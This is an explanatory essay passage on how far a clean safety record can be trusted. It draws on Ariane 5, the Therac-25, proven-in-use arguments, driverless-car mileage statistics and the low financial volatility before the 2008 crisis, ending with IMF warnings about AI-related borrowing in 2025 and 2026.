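Ariane 5's guidance units, which measured the rocket's motion, were almost the same as Ariane 4's. Part of their software lined up the sensors before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, though it had no use after lift-off. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the extra running time to a request, made more than ten years earlier, for a way to restart a countdown quickly if it stopped in the last few seconds. The feature had helped once, in 1989. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and didn't need it, but the team kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

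During those 40 seconds, the software calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and stored it in a space that could hold no value above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the number always fitted. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, so the number became too large and the guidance computer shut down. The backup computer, which ran the same program, had shut down for the same reason a twentieth of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then read the failed unit's error report as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a turn that had not happened.

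Programmers had identified seven variables that might cause this kind of error. They protected four and left three, including this one, unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They reasoned that those three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. For this variable, that was true only on Ariane 4's flight path.

The Ariane 4 record no longer applied because the operational profile had changed. A program that fails above 32,767 and one that can handle any value would both have survived every Ariane 4 flight, so the likelihood ratio between them was 1. Similarly, the Shuttle's 24 warm launches gave no evidence about whether a joint would fail in the cold.

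A ground test would have exposed the fault. When investigators later ran the software with data from the actual flight, it failed in the same way. But the project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it before the launch. Engineers had also planned to include the real units in simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead, partly because they considered the units already qualified. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted that the arguments for this decision were technically valid, but saw "a definite risk" in relying on "previous use on Ariane 4".

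### Therac-25: the same fault without the interlocks

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs these accidents from official documents and lawsuits.

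AECL had reused some software routines from an earlier machine, the Therac-20, in the Therac-25. The Therac-20 also had hardware interlocks, which could block a dangerous treatment even if the software failed. AECL relied more on the computer for this protection in the Therac-25 and did not duplicate all of the interlocks. After patients died in Tyler, Texas, people discovered that the Therac-20 contained the same software error, but its interlocks had limited the consequences.

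Ariane 5 exposed its software to new conditions, whereas the Therac-25 removed interlocks that had backed up the software on the Therac-20. The Therac-20's safe years were evidence about the software and interlocks working together. If the interlocks stopped every overdose, a machine with faulty software was as likely to have a clean record as one with perfect software. AECL would have learned much more from a count of how often the interlocks had tripped, since each case was a precursor to an accident.

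Leveson and Turner call it naive to assume that reused software is safer because it has already been used extensively. They argue that safety is a property of the whole system, and that rewriting a program with a clean, simple design may often be safer than reusing it. AECL repaired software faults in the Therac-25 as they were found, but those repairs did not make the machine safe.

One of the faults also became more likely to occur as operators gained experience. It appeared only if an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, and operators needed practice to type that fast. The first months of safe treatment were therefore weak evidence that later months would be safe, even on an unaltered machine.

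### "Proven in use"

Safety standards allow engineers to argue that a product is "proven in use", meaning that its service history shows it is safe enough for a new application. The product might be an off-the-shelf component, or one that a certifier approved for a less demanding job. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) sets out when such an argument is valid. Schäbe works for a certification company, TÜV Rheinland, and Braband for Siemens.

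They start from a program that contains many separate faults, each of which its surroundings trigger rarely and independently. If the pattern of inputs doesn't change over time, the failures arrive at a constant average rate, whatever the details of the individual faults. An engineer can use the simple formula from the dam example without knowing how the program works inside, provided three requirements hold:

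- The old conditions of use are typical of the new ones, and all the units in the record are similar. A unit whose software someone has corrected usually counts as a different product.
- Every failure is visible, and someone records it.
- Someone records how long each unit was in use, including when it was out of service.

Ariane 5 broke the requirement about typical conditions. The Therac-20's interlocks hid software failures, and removing them made the Therac-25 a different system.

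Both records were also too short to meet even the lowest of the four safety levels in the standard IEC 61508, which requires 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure. The rule of three gives that figure for a limit of one failure in 100,000 hours. Schäbe and Braband estimate that the Therac-25 had treated patients about 50,000 times before its first accident, and generously count each treatment as an hour. Ariane 4 made 116 flights of roughly an hour each, including those after 1996.

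Some standards recommend less operating experience than is needed to show that a system meets their failure limits. A European railway standard recommends a million hours of operation and at least two years of experience for its two highest safety levels. By the rule of three, a million hours without a failure show only that failures happen less than about three times per million hours. The failure rates allowed at those two levels are 30 and 300 times lower.

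Engineers want a proven-in-use argument when a product moves to a new setting, but the argument is valid only if that setting resembles the old one. They cannot establish that resemblance from the service record. For Ariane 5, they could have checked it by comparing the rocket's flight path with Ariane 4's.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars make the comparison harder because the software, the streets and the size of the fleet all change while the miles accumulate.

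Discussions of driverless-car safety usually start from a 2016 calculation by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation. They found that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than average American drivers. This is the rule of three again, applied to a human rate of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. Strigini, in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, equates this distance to 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour for twelve and a half years.

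Good evidence gathered before the road tests can reduce the number of miles needed. If an assessor is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target, 69 million miles are enough. If she starts out only 10% confident that they meet their developers' goal, a cautious calculation gives a higher mileage than RAND's.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had tested its cars over more than 20 million miles of public road by 2020. By September 2025 its cars had driven about 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company reported that they had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries, and about 80% fewer with any injury, than human drivers in the same cities over the same distance. Human drivers have enough injury crashes over that many miles that luck is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

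The record is much weaker evidence about deaths. At the average human rate, 127 million miles would be expected to produce about 1.4 deaths, with a 25% chance of none. A fleet ten times safer would have an 87% chance of none. A record with no deaths over that distance would therefore be only about 3.5 times as likely for the safer fleet.

Waymo's record also included at least two fatal crashes. In both, someone else ran into the Waymo from behind. The human death rate counts every death, whoever was to blame, so a fair comparison has to include these crashes, though someone asking only whether Waymo's software causes deaths might leave them out. Two crashes are too few to show which rate is lower. The injury figures are some evidence about deaths, because many of the same mistakes cause both minor and fatal crashes. That makes them better evidence than lost-time injuries were about a blowout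 on the *Deepwater Horizon*, but a rare mistake that is nearly always fatal might still not show up in them.

RAND's calculation also assumes that all the miles carry the same risk. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that companies update their cars and move them to new places during testing. They suggest that treating the risk as constant may be a fair approximation in one case, where a simple safety system prevents most accidents whatever the main software does, and engineers leave that system alone while they update the rest.

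Without such a system, the total mileage can be misleading. Suppose a fleet's yearly mileage doubles every year, and the company releases a major new version every three months. Even at the end of its three months, the latest version will have driven only about 16% of the fleet's total miles, or about 20 million out of 127 million.

Some developers also point to falling numbers of disengagements, the moments when a human driver takes over from the software. Zhao and colleagues think the trend is useful for planning but argue against basing safety decisions on it.

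American drivers must stop when a school bus has stopped with its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing the road. In October 2025 the federal road-safety regulator opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted about twenty similar cases in the first months of the school year. According to the district, five of them happened after Waymo said it had updated the software to fix the problem. In December Waymo recalled the software in more than 3,000 cars.

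The crash statistics did not show this, because nobody had been hit. Total mileage was also a poor measure of exposure, because the relevant number is how many stopped school buses a car encounters. A car encounters none at night or during the summer holidays, just as a program can run for three years without encountering a leap day.

### Is the new version at least as safe?

*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) looks for a justified position between discarding a car's old record after an update and counting the old miles in full. Strigini thinks discarding the record would be crazy if the update was meant to make the car safer, while counting the miles in full would repeat the mistake made with Ariane 5. The paper uses conservative Bayesian inference, so its results give the lowest confidence consistent with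 what an assessor believes.

The assessor needs some belief about how the new version compares with the old one. An obvious choice is "there is a 90% chance that the new version is at least as safe", but this turns out to be too vague. To see why, suppose her beliefs are these:

| Old version | New version | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Good (one fatal crash per 100 million miles) | Good | 60% |
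| Bad (one per 10 million miles) | Bad | 30% |
| Perfect | Bad | 10% |

The new version is at least as safe as the old one in 90% of these cases. After the old version has driven 30 million clean miles, her confidence that the new version is good has risen from 60% to about 80%, because a bad old version would probably have crashed by then. But her confidence has fallen to 45% after 200 million clean miles and to 4% after 500 million. A merely good old version would hardly ever go that long without a crash, so the old version is probably perfect, and she believed that if the old version was perfect, the new one would be bad.

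Her beliefs are odd, but they are consistent with the 90% statement, so a cautious method has to allow for them. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier, more general calculation. Confidence in the new version rose until the old one had about 500 million successes, then fell.

They avoid the problem with a stronger belief, which they call unconditional improvement. The assessor must be equally confident that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, however safe the old one really is. She could defend this belief if engineers had kept the old system and added an independent safety monitor that can step in. The new system should then fail only in situations where the old one would have failed too, unless the analysis is mistaken. AECL did the reverse when it left out interlocks. An update that makes trips faster doesn't justify the belief either,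 since nobody designed it to improve safety.

Under unconditional improvement, a longer clean record with the old version never lowers confidence in the new one, but doubt about the improvement limits how much the record can help. If the assessor is 95% sure that the new version is no worse, even an endless clean record with the old version guarantees only 95% confidence in the new one at release.

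The next table shows how much that is worth. The cars must have no more than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and their developers aimed for one per billion miles. Before any road testing, the assessor is 70% confident that a version has met that aim.

| Clean miles with the new version | Confidence without the old record | Confidence with an endless clean old record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 95% |
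| 50 million | 79% | 97% |
| 100 million | 85% | 98% |
| 200 million | 93% | 99.1% |
| 400 million | 98.8% | 99.9% |

Without the old record, the new version would need about 233 million clean miles to reach 95%. The old record can therefore greatly reduce the driving needed, especially when the new version has few miles of its own. If the assessor were only 80% sure that the update was no worse, the last column would start at 80%, and an endless clean record would have added just ten percentage points.

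A real record is finite, so it would help somewhat less than the table suggests. Frequent updates are also a problem. If each of ten updates has an independent 95% chance of being no worse than the version before, the chance that none of them made the system worse is only about 60%. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and her colleagues leave the analysis of records that span several changes for future work.

### Letting the fleet grow in steps

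Most companies begin with a few driverless cars and add more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how fast a company can expand its fleet at a chosen level of risk. They ask how likely the fleet is to get through its next period without an accident, rather than trying to show that the cars meet a lifetime target.

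In their example, an assessor is 80% confident before road testing that the car has no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres, a rate low enough to ignore in a small trial. She will accept up to a 10% chance of an accident in the next period. Each clean record then justifies three times as much further driving as the record contains:

| Month | Cars on the road | Clean car-months by the end | Further car-months justified |
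|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

If the company then keeps its fleet at nine cars, they will use up the 39 car-months in a little over four months. By then the record will be longer and will justify more driving.

The multiple of three depends on the assessor's starting confidence of 80%. For the case where the car is not as safe as she hopes, the calculation uses the least favourable accident rate, as it did for software that may be fault-free. If she had started at 50%, the chance of an accident in the next period could be as high as 30%. With no prior belief, the formula for failure-free software gives a 75% chance of an accident while the fleet drives three times its previous total.

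The 10% limit also applies to each period separately. If the car belongs to the unsafe 20%, a fleet that keeps growing will eventually have an accident. The risk over the whole roll-out can therefore approach 20%, even though the risk in each period looked no higher than 10%.

A growing fleet drives more each year, so its clean record covers less time. Suppose a clean record justifies five times as much driving as has already been done. A fleet of fixed size with one clean year behind it could run for five more years. If a factory had instead been adding cars at a steady rate during that year and kept doing so, the record would cover about another year and a half. In another example, a factory quadruples production after five years, which cuts the period covered from 7.2 years to 4.5. If the fleet grows exponentially, the estimated risk for the next period never falls, as with the chemical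 plant whose hazard kept doubling.

Bishop and colleagues think the method could cover the whole working life of vehicles with a simple, unchanging job, such as driverless trucks in a mine. For cars on public roads, they recommend it only for the early stages. Driving in summer is a poor guide to safety in winter, and one test car can't cover every region where the fleet will operate. The record carries over to an updated car only if someone can show that the update didn't make the car less safe. A single accident removes all the confidence the method had provided, which they consider reasonable for a car that was supposed to have almost no accidents.

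Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in driverless-car safety, objects to the approach itself. In a 2022 talk, *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance*, he argued that it puts other road users at undue risk, whether the company relies on miles alone or on a belief that the car is "probably perfect". He made the same objection to phased updates, in which a company tries a new version on part of its fleet first. He proposed that companies instead build up confidence in the safety case step by step. The safety case is the full argument and evidence that a vehicle is safe.

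His objection matters in the worked example because the first car has no record in its first month, so the public's safety depends entirely on whatever justified the 80%. If that figure is a guess, so is the 10% limit, and pedestrians bear the consequences without having agreed to take part.

Bishop and his colleagues say the 80% has to come from evidence such as simulation, laboratory tests and driving on closed tracks, much of which would belong in a safety case anyway. They would let clean miles justify a larger fleet once the prior evidence is good enough, whereas Koopman wants the safety case to justify each increase. His approach is safer for the public if assessors tend to be overconfident. But no safety case can be complete before a car has driven in real traffic, so he too needs some way to decide how many cars to allow at first.

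### When the log records only "failure"

Schäbe and Braband require a record of every failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that a bare count of failures can still be misleading. They consider a safety monitor that checks a driverless car's planned movements and intervenes if it detects danger. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a real danger. A coarse log records that the monitor failed but not which type of failure occurred.

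As long as there have been no failures, the missing detail makes no difference. It matters a great deal after the first one. In one of their examples, the monitor has made about 900 billion correct decisions and then fails once. An assessor with the coarse log can regain 95% confidence after roughly ten billion more correct decisions. An assessor who knows which kind of failure it was needs about ten trillion, a thousand times as many. (The numbers are illustrative and don't describe a real car.)

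The assessor with more information needs more evidence because a failure of a known kind can be stronger evidence against the monitor. A monitor that meets the requirement might make nearly all its mistakes by intervening unnecessarily, in which case a missed danger would strongly suggest that this monitor doesn't meet it. The coarse log doesn't show which kind of mistake occurred, so even the most pessimistic calculation from the logged data can be too optimistic. If the assessor can't rule out that an acceptable monitor would never make one of the two kinds of mistake, then after a single failure of known kind, no number of later successes is enough to restore her confidence.

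Salako and Muhammad recommend that an assessor whose log doesn't show the type of each failure repeat the calculation for every possible mix of failures and use the lowest result. After two failures, for example, she would run it once for two missed dangers, once for two unnecessary interventions, and once for one of each.

Keeping a better log is hard because when the monitor makes a car brake and no crash follows, someone has to work out whether there would have been one otherwise. Engineers usually simulate what the car and the people around it would have done. The simulation may be wrong, and Salako and Muhammad's calculations don't allow for that.

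## The Great Moderation: low volatility before the 2008 financial crisis

In finance, a calm period can itself create danger, because people who see little risk borrow more, and their debts make the next shock harder to survive. This is called endogenous risk. The hypothetical dam had the same problem, since its operators kept raising the reservoir after each good decade. The driverless car is different because a clean record doesn't make it drive worse.

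The best-known case is the Great Moderation, a period beginning in the mid-1980s when the US economy grew much more steadily than before. Then house prices fell, large banks failed or needed rescue in 2008, and output shrank by about 4% in the year to mid-2009.

### Steady growth and three explanations for it

Economists measure the steadiness of growth by its standard deviation, which shows how far growth typically strays from its average. In *Has the Business Cycle Changed and Why?*, James Stock and Mark Watson put the standard deviation of annual US growth at 2.7% for 1960 to 1983 and 1.6% for 1984 to 2001. By decade, their figures are 2.0% for the 1960s, 2.7% for the 1970s, 2.6% for the 1980s and 1.5% for 1990 to 2001. The change was abrupt, and researchers date it to the first quarter of 1984. Stock and Watson's *Has the Business Cycle Changed?* (2003) showed that growth also became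 steadier in most of the other large rich economies. In 1996 the Wall Street Journal reported a growing consensus that the business cycle had been tamed.

In his speech *The Great Moderation* (2004), Ben Bernanke, then a governor of the Federal Reserve and later its chairman, grouped the possible causes of the low volatility as better policy, structural change and good luck. Central banks might have learned to control inflation without causing recessions. Businesses might have become better at absorbing shocks, for example by using computers to manage their stocks of goods. Or the shocks might have been smaller.

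The three explanations have different implications for the future. Bernanke pointed out that if the calm was mostly luck, the volatility of the 1970s could return at any time. But all three explanations were consistent with twenty calm years, so economists couldn't tell from the calm which was right.

Stock and Watson used economic models to simulate the years after 1984 as if the Federal Reserve had kept its pre-1979 policies. In the simulations, inflation was clearly worse but output was about as steady as it had actually been, so they favoured luck as the explanation for the steadier output. The economist Brad DeLong had been teaching his students that better monetary policy deserved the credit, but he wrote in a published comment (DeLong 2003) that their paper would make him rethink.

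Bernanke still gave much of the credit to policy. He doubted that shocks had become smaller, since there had been tension in the Middle East and a series of financial crises abroad in the 1990s. He also argued that good policy can look like good luck in such models, because some of its benefits show up as a calmer environment. The structural changes he thought might have made the economy more stable included deeper and more sophisticated financial markets, which many people blamed for the crisis four years later.

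Two decades of quarterly growth figures were good evidence that the economy's ordinary ups and downs had become smaller, but the absence of a major US banking crisis since the savings and loan failures of the 1980s and early 1990s was much weaker evidence that such crises had stopped. *Learning from History* (Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer, 2018) estimates that a typical rich country has a banking crisis once every 37 years. At that rate, a country has a 67% chance of going fifteen years without one, so fifteen quiet years are only 1.5 times as likely if banking crises no longer happen as they are if nothing has changed.

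### How calm years lowered the estimates

Suppose an analyst in 2006 wanted to estimate the chance that US output would fall by 4% over a year. She assumes that growth averages 3% and follows a bell curve. She gets about 1 in 160,000 if she uses the standard deviation of growth from 1984 to 2001, but about 1 in 210 if she uses the one from 1960 to 1983. Growth doesn't follow a bell curve exactly, so neither figure is reliable, but the choice of years changes the answer by a factor of nearly 800.

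Many banks controlled their trading with value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, such as on one day in a hundred. Analysts usually estimate it from past prices, and the international rules of 1996 let banks use as little as one year of them. If markets crash once in fifty years on average, a one-year history has a 98% chance of containing no crash, and a five-year history has a 90% chance.

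Ignoring the turbulent 1970s lowered the estimated risk, unlike discounting the chemical plant's quiet early years, which raised it. That difference remains even if, as banks could argue, old prices stop being relevant when markets change.

House prices had a longer record. By 2006 the United States had gone about seventy years without a large nationwide fall, although prices had slumped in Texas, California and New England at different times. By the rule of three, seventy years without a fall give a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 23 on the yearly risk, but many lenders and investors behaved as if the risk were close to zero.

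That belief mattered because of how banks packaged mortgages. They pooled thousands of loans and sold the income in layers, called tranches. Investors in the bottom tranche took the first losses, and those in the top tranche lost money only if a great many borrowers defaulted at once. Boz and Mendoza (2010), in *Financial Innovation, the Discovery of Risk, and the U.S. Credit Crisis*, describe how this structure supported the belief that the new securities were so well diversified that they carried virtually no risk.

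For example, suppose a top layer loses money only if house prices crash in at least three of five regions in the same decade, and each region has a 10% chance of a crash. If the regions are independent, the chance of a loss is 0.9%. If they all crash together or not at all, it is 10%. Regions had slumped at different times, which made independence look plausible but didn't show what would happen if lenders everywhere loosened their standards at once. Similarly, separately written computer programs looked independent until something was hard for all of them.

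### From cautious to fragile borrowing

These are all mistakes about the size of an existing danger. The economist Hyman Minsky, who used the phrase "stability is destabilizing", argued that calm also adds to the danger.

Minsky sorted borrowers by how they expect to repay. A hedge borrower, the cautious kind, can pay both the interest and the original loan out of income. A speculative borrower can pay the interest but has to take out a new loan when the old one falls due. A Ponzi borrower can't cover the interest and depends on the house or business going up in value.

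Just after a crisis, lenders accept mostly cautious borrowers. When few of them default, the lenders' rules start to look too strict, and a lender who relaxes them wins customers from one who doesn't. Speculative borrowers then repay too, because new loans are easy to get. The lending pushes up house prices, so for a while even the Ponzi borrowers can sell at a profit or borrow against the gain. The default rate stays low throughout, although the borrowers have changed. By the end, the Ponzi borrowers can't pay if prices merely stop rising.

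Success wore down safety margins on the Shuttle in a similar way, but in finance competition speeds up the process. A cautious NASA manager did not lose launches to a rival agency.

### A risk limit that loosens in calm markets

Minsky's account depends on people becoming optimistic, but banks can end up in the same position just by following a fixed rule. Danielsson and his colleagues build on research by Adrian and Shin, who found that financial firms borrow more in booms and traced this to risk management. A bank with a fixed value-at-risk limit can hold more assets when measured volatility falls.

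Suppose a bank must hold enough equity (its owners' money) to cover a fall in its assets of three times their yearly volatility. If measured volatility is σ, its leverage (assets divided by equity) can be at most 1/(3σ).

| Measured volatility | Maximum leverage | Fall in assets that wipes out the bank | Assets the bank must sell after a 1% fall, per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 8.3 | 12% | $7 |
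| 2% | 16.7 | 6% | $16 |
| 1% | 33.3 | 3% | $32 |

Suppose that apart from these ordinary movements, the assets have a 1 in 50 chance each year of crashing by 8%. When measured volatility is 4%, the bank would survive a crash with a third of its equity left. After ten calm years, measured volatility has fallen to 2% and the bank has borrowed up to the new limit, so the same crash would destroy it. Crashes are no more common, but the bank's chance of failing in a crash has risen from almost nothing to 2% a year.

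The ten calm years were also evidence that crashes might not happen at all. If crashes have a 1 in 50 chance each year, the chance of a calm decade is 82%. An observer who began with a 50% probability that crashes are possible should therefore lower it to 45%, which lowers the expected yearly chance of a crash from 1% to 0.9%. The bank gave up half its cushion even though the estimated danger had fallen only slightly.

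The last column of the table shows how a small loss can grow. With leverage of 16.7, the bank has $6 of equity for every $100 of assets. After a 1% fall it has $99 of assets and $5 of equity, which can support only $83 of assets, so it has to sell about $16 worth. If the fall also pushes measured volatility back up to 4%, the limit tightens and the bank has to sell $57 worth instead. One bank might find buyers, but if every bank follows a similar rule, they all have to sell at once. That lowers prices and raises measured volatility again, which could turn the 1% fall into the 8% crash.

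Brunnermeier and Sannikov call a related effect the volatility paradox. Their 2014 model separates shocks from outside the financial system, such as bad news about the economy, from the extra losses that the system creates through forced selling. When outside shocks get smaller, banks borrow more, and the losses from forced selling need not shrink. Danielsson and colleagues summarise the model as showing that low volatility can raise the probability of a crisis.

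The paradox depends on how much banks raise their leverage when volatility falls. If the bank in the table had kept its leverage at 8.3 as markets calmed, the calm would have made it safer. Regulators who want to keep low volatility from leading to higher leverage therefore set limits that don't depend on measured volatility, such as a fixed minimum of equity for each dollar of assets.

### Careful learners in a new financial world

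Boz and Mendoza show that even people who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule can become overoptimistic if the financial system is new and they have been lucky. Using too few years of data or a crude rule is therefore not the only possible explanation.

In Boz and Mendoza's model, households borrow against land. Before 1997 they can borrow up to 64% of its value. Then financial innovation raises the limit to 93%. The real innovations behind this change include mortgage securities, credit default swaps (a kind of insurance against default, which JPMorgan first issued in 1997) and laws that loosened the rules on banks and derivatives. In any quarter, credit may tighten and the limit may fall back to 64%. The households know both limits, but they don't know how likely a switch is, because the new system has no history.

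They start out as if they had already seen 0.3 quarters in which easy credit continued and 0.3 in which it ended. These are imaginary events, like those in the priors for the chemical plant. After T quarters of easy credit in a row, their estimate of the chance that it ends in the next quarter is

0.3 / (T + 0.6)

After forty quarters of easy credit, from 1997 to the end of 2006, the households put the chance of it ending in the next quarter at 0.7%. Boz and Mendoza set the true chance at 3.6%, because credit booms in rich countries have lasted about seven years on average. The households therefore underestimate the risk almost fivefold, even though they reason correctly. Their run of luck was not extraordinary either, since easy credit, once it had begun, had about a 24% chance of lasting through the other 39 quarters.

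Much of the optimism comes from the prior, which matters as much here as it did for the plant. If the households had started with one imaginary quarter of each kind, their estimate after forty quarters would have been 2.4%, only a third too low. Boz and Mendoza chose 0.3 because it makes the model match the small extra return that investors demanded on a common type of mortgage security in 1997. They argue that a better measure of that return would have implied even more optimism.

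The households' debts grow along with their confidence. Easy credit raises the price of land, which lets them borrow more. When credit tightens in 2007, they have to sell land to cut their debts, which lowers its price and reduces how much they can borrow. They also become too pessimistic, because they learned nothing during ten years of easy credit about how long tight credit lasts.

The model accounts for 69% of the rise in US households' net debt between 1997 and 2006, and 53% of the rise in residential land prices. The effects are nearly twice as large when the model includes both learning and the borrowing limit as when it leaves out either one. Boz and Mendoza acknowledge that reckless lending, bad incentives and weak supervision also contributed to the boom, but leave these out to see how much learning could explain without them.

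The model doesn't explain why credit tightened in 2007, because Boz and Mendoza impose the switch to tight credit from outside. The switch is equally likely every quarter, however much households owe. Good years in this model make a crash more damaging but no more likely, whereas they made the bank in the table more likely to fail. Someone who estimated only the chance that credit would tighten could be right every year and still miss the growing damage a crash would do.

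### Volatility and banking crises since 1800

If the theories are right, low volatility should come before crises. Danielsson and colleagues tested this with stock prices from 60 countries. The longest series, for the United States and Britain, begin in 1800. The data run to 2010 and cover 259 banking crises, defined as years when banks closed, merged, came under public control or needed large-scale government help.

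For each country and year, they calculated volatility as the standard deviation of twelve monthly inflation-adjusted stock returns. They then compared it with that country's own trend, calculated only from data available at the time. "Low volatility" is how far volatility falls below this trend, so a year that would be turbulent in Switzerland can count as calm in Turkey.

After allowing for inflation, government debt and other conditions, Danielsson and colleagues found that long spells of unusually low volatility predicted banking crises, but the level of volatility did not. When volatility had been 1% further below trend over the previous five years, the chance of a crisis starting was about 1% higher. If both figures are percentage points, a typical rich country would go from a crisis every 37 years to about one every 27. The effect was smaller when volatility was measured over one year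 (0.64%) or ten years (0.84%). They suggest that people need a few years of calm before they change their behaviour, and that after a long time the calm no longer seems unusual.

They also examined whether borrowing explained the link, using shorter data sets. In 37 countries since the 1960s, low volatility tended to come before unusually high credit relative to the size of the economy. In 31 countries since the 1980s, it came before higher leverage at financial firms, even after they accounted for growth in lending. One would expect this if banks respond to calm by taking more risk as well as lending more.

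High volatility predicted banking crises less consistently. Over the whole period, there was only weak evidence that it made them more likely. It did predict them in emerging economies and in the years after 1945, but not between 1985 and 2006. The 2016 version of the paper also looked at stock market crises, which were more likely after either unusually high or unusually low volatility. High volatility is therefore not a sign of safety, and it may reflect uncertainty that is already hurting the economy.

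Some of the data showed no link between low volatility and crises. The link was absent before the First World War, when few people owned shares and most banks were partnerships whose owners stood to lose their own money. It was also absent in 24 rich countries between 1967 and 2006, with either of two lists of crises. Danielsson and colleagues attribute this second result to the small number of crises in the sample. That is a fair explanation, but those are the countries and years closest to the Great Moderation.

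The result is also hard to apply to 2008 because the study measures stock prices, while the Great Moderation was a calm in output and inflation. Averaged across countries, stock market volatility was at its highest between 1985 and 2006. US markets were calm in the last few years before the crisis, which fits the theory, but a few years of quiet share prices are a different and shorter record than twenty years of steady growth.

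### Objections

Most calm periods end without a crisis. In June 2014 Janet Yellen, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said she was concerned that low volatility might encourage people to take more risk. No US banking crisis followed in the next five years. This is weak evidence against her concern, because the chance of five years without a crisis is 87% if crises come every 37 years on average, and 83% if they come every 27. But it shows how little an official could have done with the warning.

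Danielsson and colleagues report that, given a randomly chosen crisis year and ordinary year, low volatility correctly identifies the crisis year 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Suppose a central bank used an indicator of roughly this quality and set it to warn before 70% of crises, with false alarms in 30% of other years. In a thousand years of national history, with 27 crises, it would give about 19 correct warnings and 292 false ones. After a warning, the chance of a crisis that year would be about 6%, up from under 3%. That increase could justify asking banks to hold more equity, but it would be a poor reason to shut down a housing market.

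Credit growth is the obvious alternative indicator. In an earlier study by Schularick and Taylor, a model based on bank lending scored 72% on the same kind of test. When Danielsson and colleagues used that study's countries and crises, low volatility scored 80% alone and 85% combined with credit growth. The models were not identical, so the eight-point gap doesn't prove that volatility is the better indicator. The combined score suggests that each indicator contains some information the other lacks. But if calm leads to crises because it leads to borrowing, a regulator who can measure borrowing directly should start with that measure.

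Whether low volatility causes lending booms is also less certain than the timing suggests. Easy credit can push up share prices and keep markets calm for a while, so low volatility could be an early symptom of a lending boom. Danielsson and colleagues controlled for interest rates and found that the calm came first, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Another objection is that the Great Moderation was real and outlived the crisis. Many economists, including Stock and Watson, declared it over after 2008. *Great Moderation and Great Recession*, however, finds that the fall in the volatility of growth persisted despite the deep recession. It links the lower volatility to the absence of fast recoveries, so the steadier growth comes with sluggish growth after a recession.

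If so, the people who thought the economy had become steadier were right about ordinary years, but they were wrong to treat steady growth as evidence about the risk of a financial crisis. The executives on the *Deepwater Horizon* similarly treated a low injury rate as evidence about the risk of a blowout. Small recessions and banking crises are more closely related than falls and blowouts, but the same deep financial markets that helped households through a bad quarter also let them build up debts that could cause a much worse downturn.

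### Official warnings in 2025 and 2026

Financial officials now tend to look for risks behind quiet markets. The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2025* (2025) was titled "Shifting Ground beneath the Calm", and the IMF thought the apparent calm hid some complacency. Share prices had recovered from a sharp fall that April, but the IMF's measure of how badly economic growth could turn out had improved only slightly.

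The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that policymakers should not judge risk by recent market performance alone. They should also examine weaknesses that could make a shock worse, such as leverage and long-term investments funded by short-term loans.

In October 2026 markets were still holding up well. Athanasios Vamvakidis, a senior IMF official, told reporters that "resilience is not necessarily safety", according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. The IMF was worried about rising government bond yields, cyberattacks and a possible fall in the value of AI-related companies.

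The closest parallel to Minsky is the change in how those companies raise money. In October 2025, according to Realtid's *IMF: Belånad AI-boom hotar världens marknader*, the IMF's chief economist argued that an AI slump need not spread to the financial system, because the boom relied mostly on equity. A year later, the largest data-centre companies accounted for 10% of the world's new investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1% in 2024. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes 14 deals in which AI companies received about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt in return for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. If one of these AI companies got into trouble, its investors would lose expected sales as well as the value of their stake.

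Investors have borrowed more too. Hedge funds' total share positions and loans for buying shares rose from 10% to about 15% of the rich economies' output after 2024, according to Realtid. In July 2026 the hedge fund Situational Awareness lost money on concentrated AI investments made largely with borrowed money. Its lenders demanded more collateral, and it had to sell, as the bank in the worked example did.

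But household debt burdens have fallen in recent years and households' net worth has risen, so the IMF thinks households are unlikely to cause the next crisis, as Hou (2026) reports in *IMF：全球金融稳定面临三大风险，主权债收益率急剧上升*. Hedge funds have also reduced some of their borrowing against government bonds without disrupting the market.

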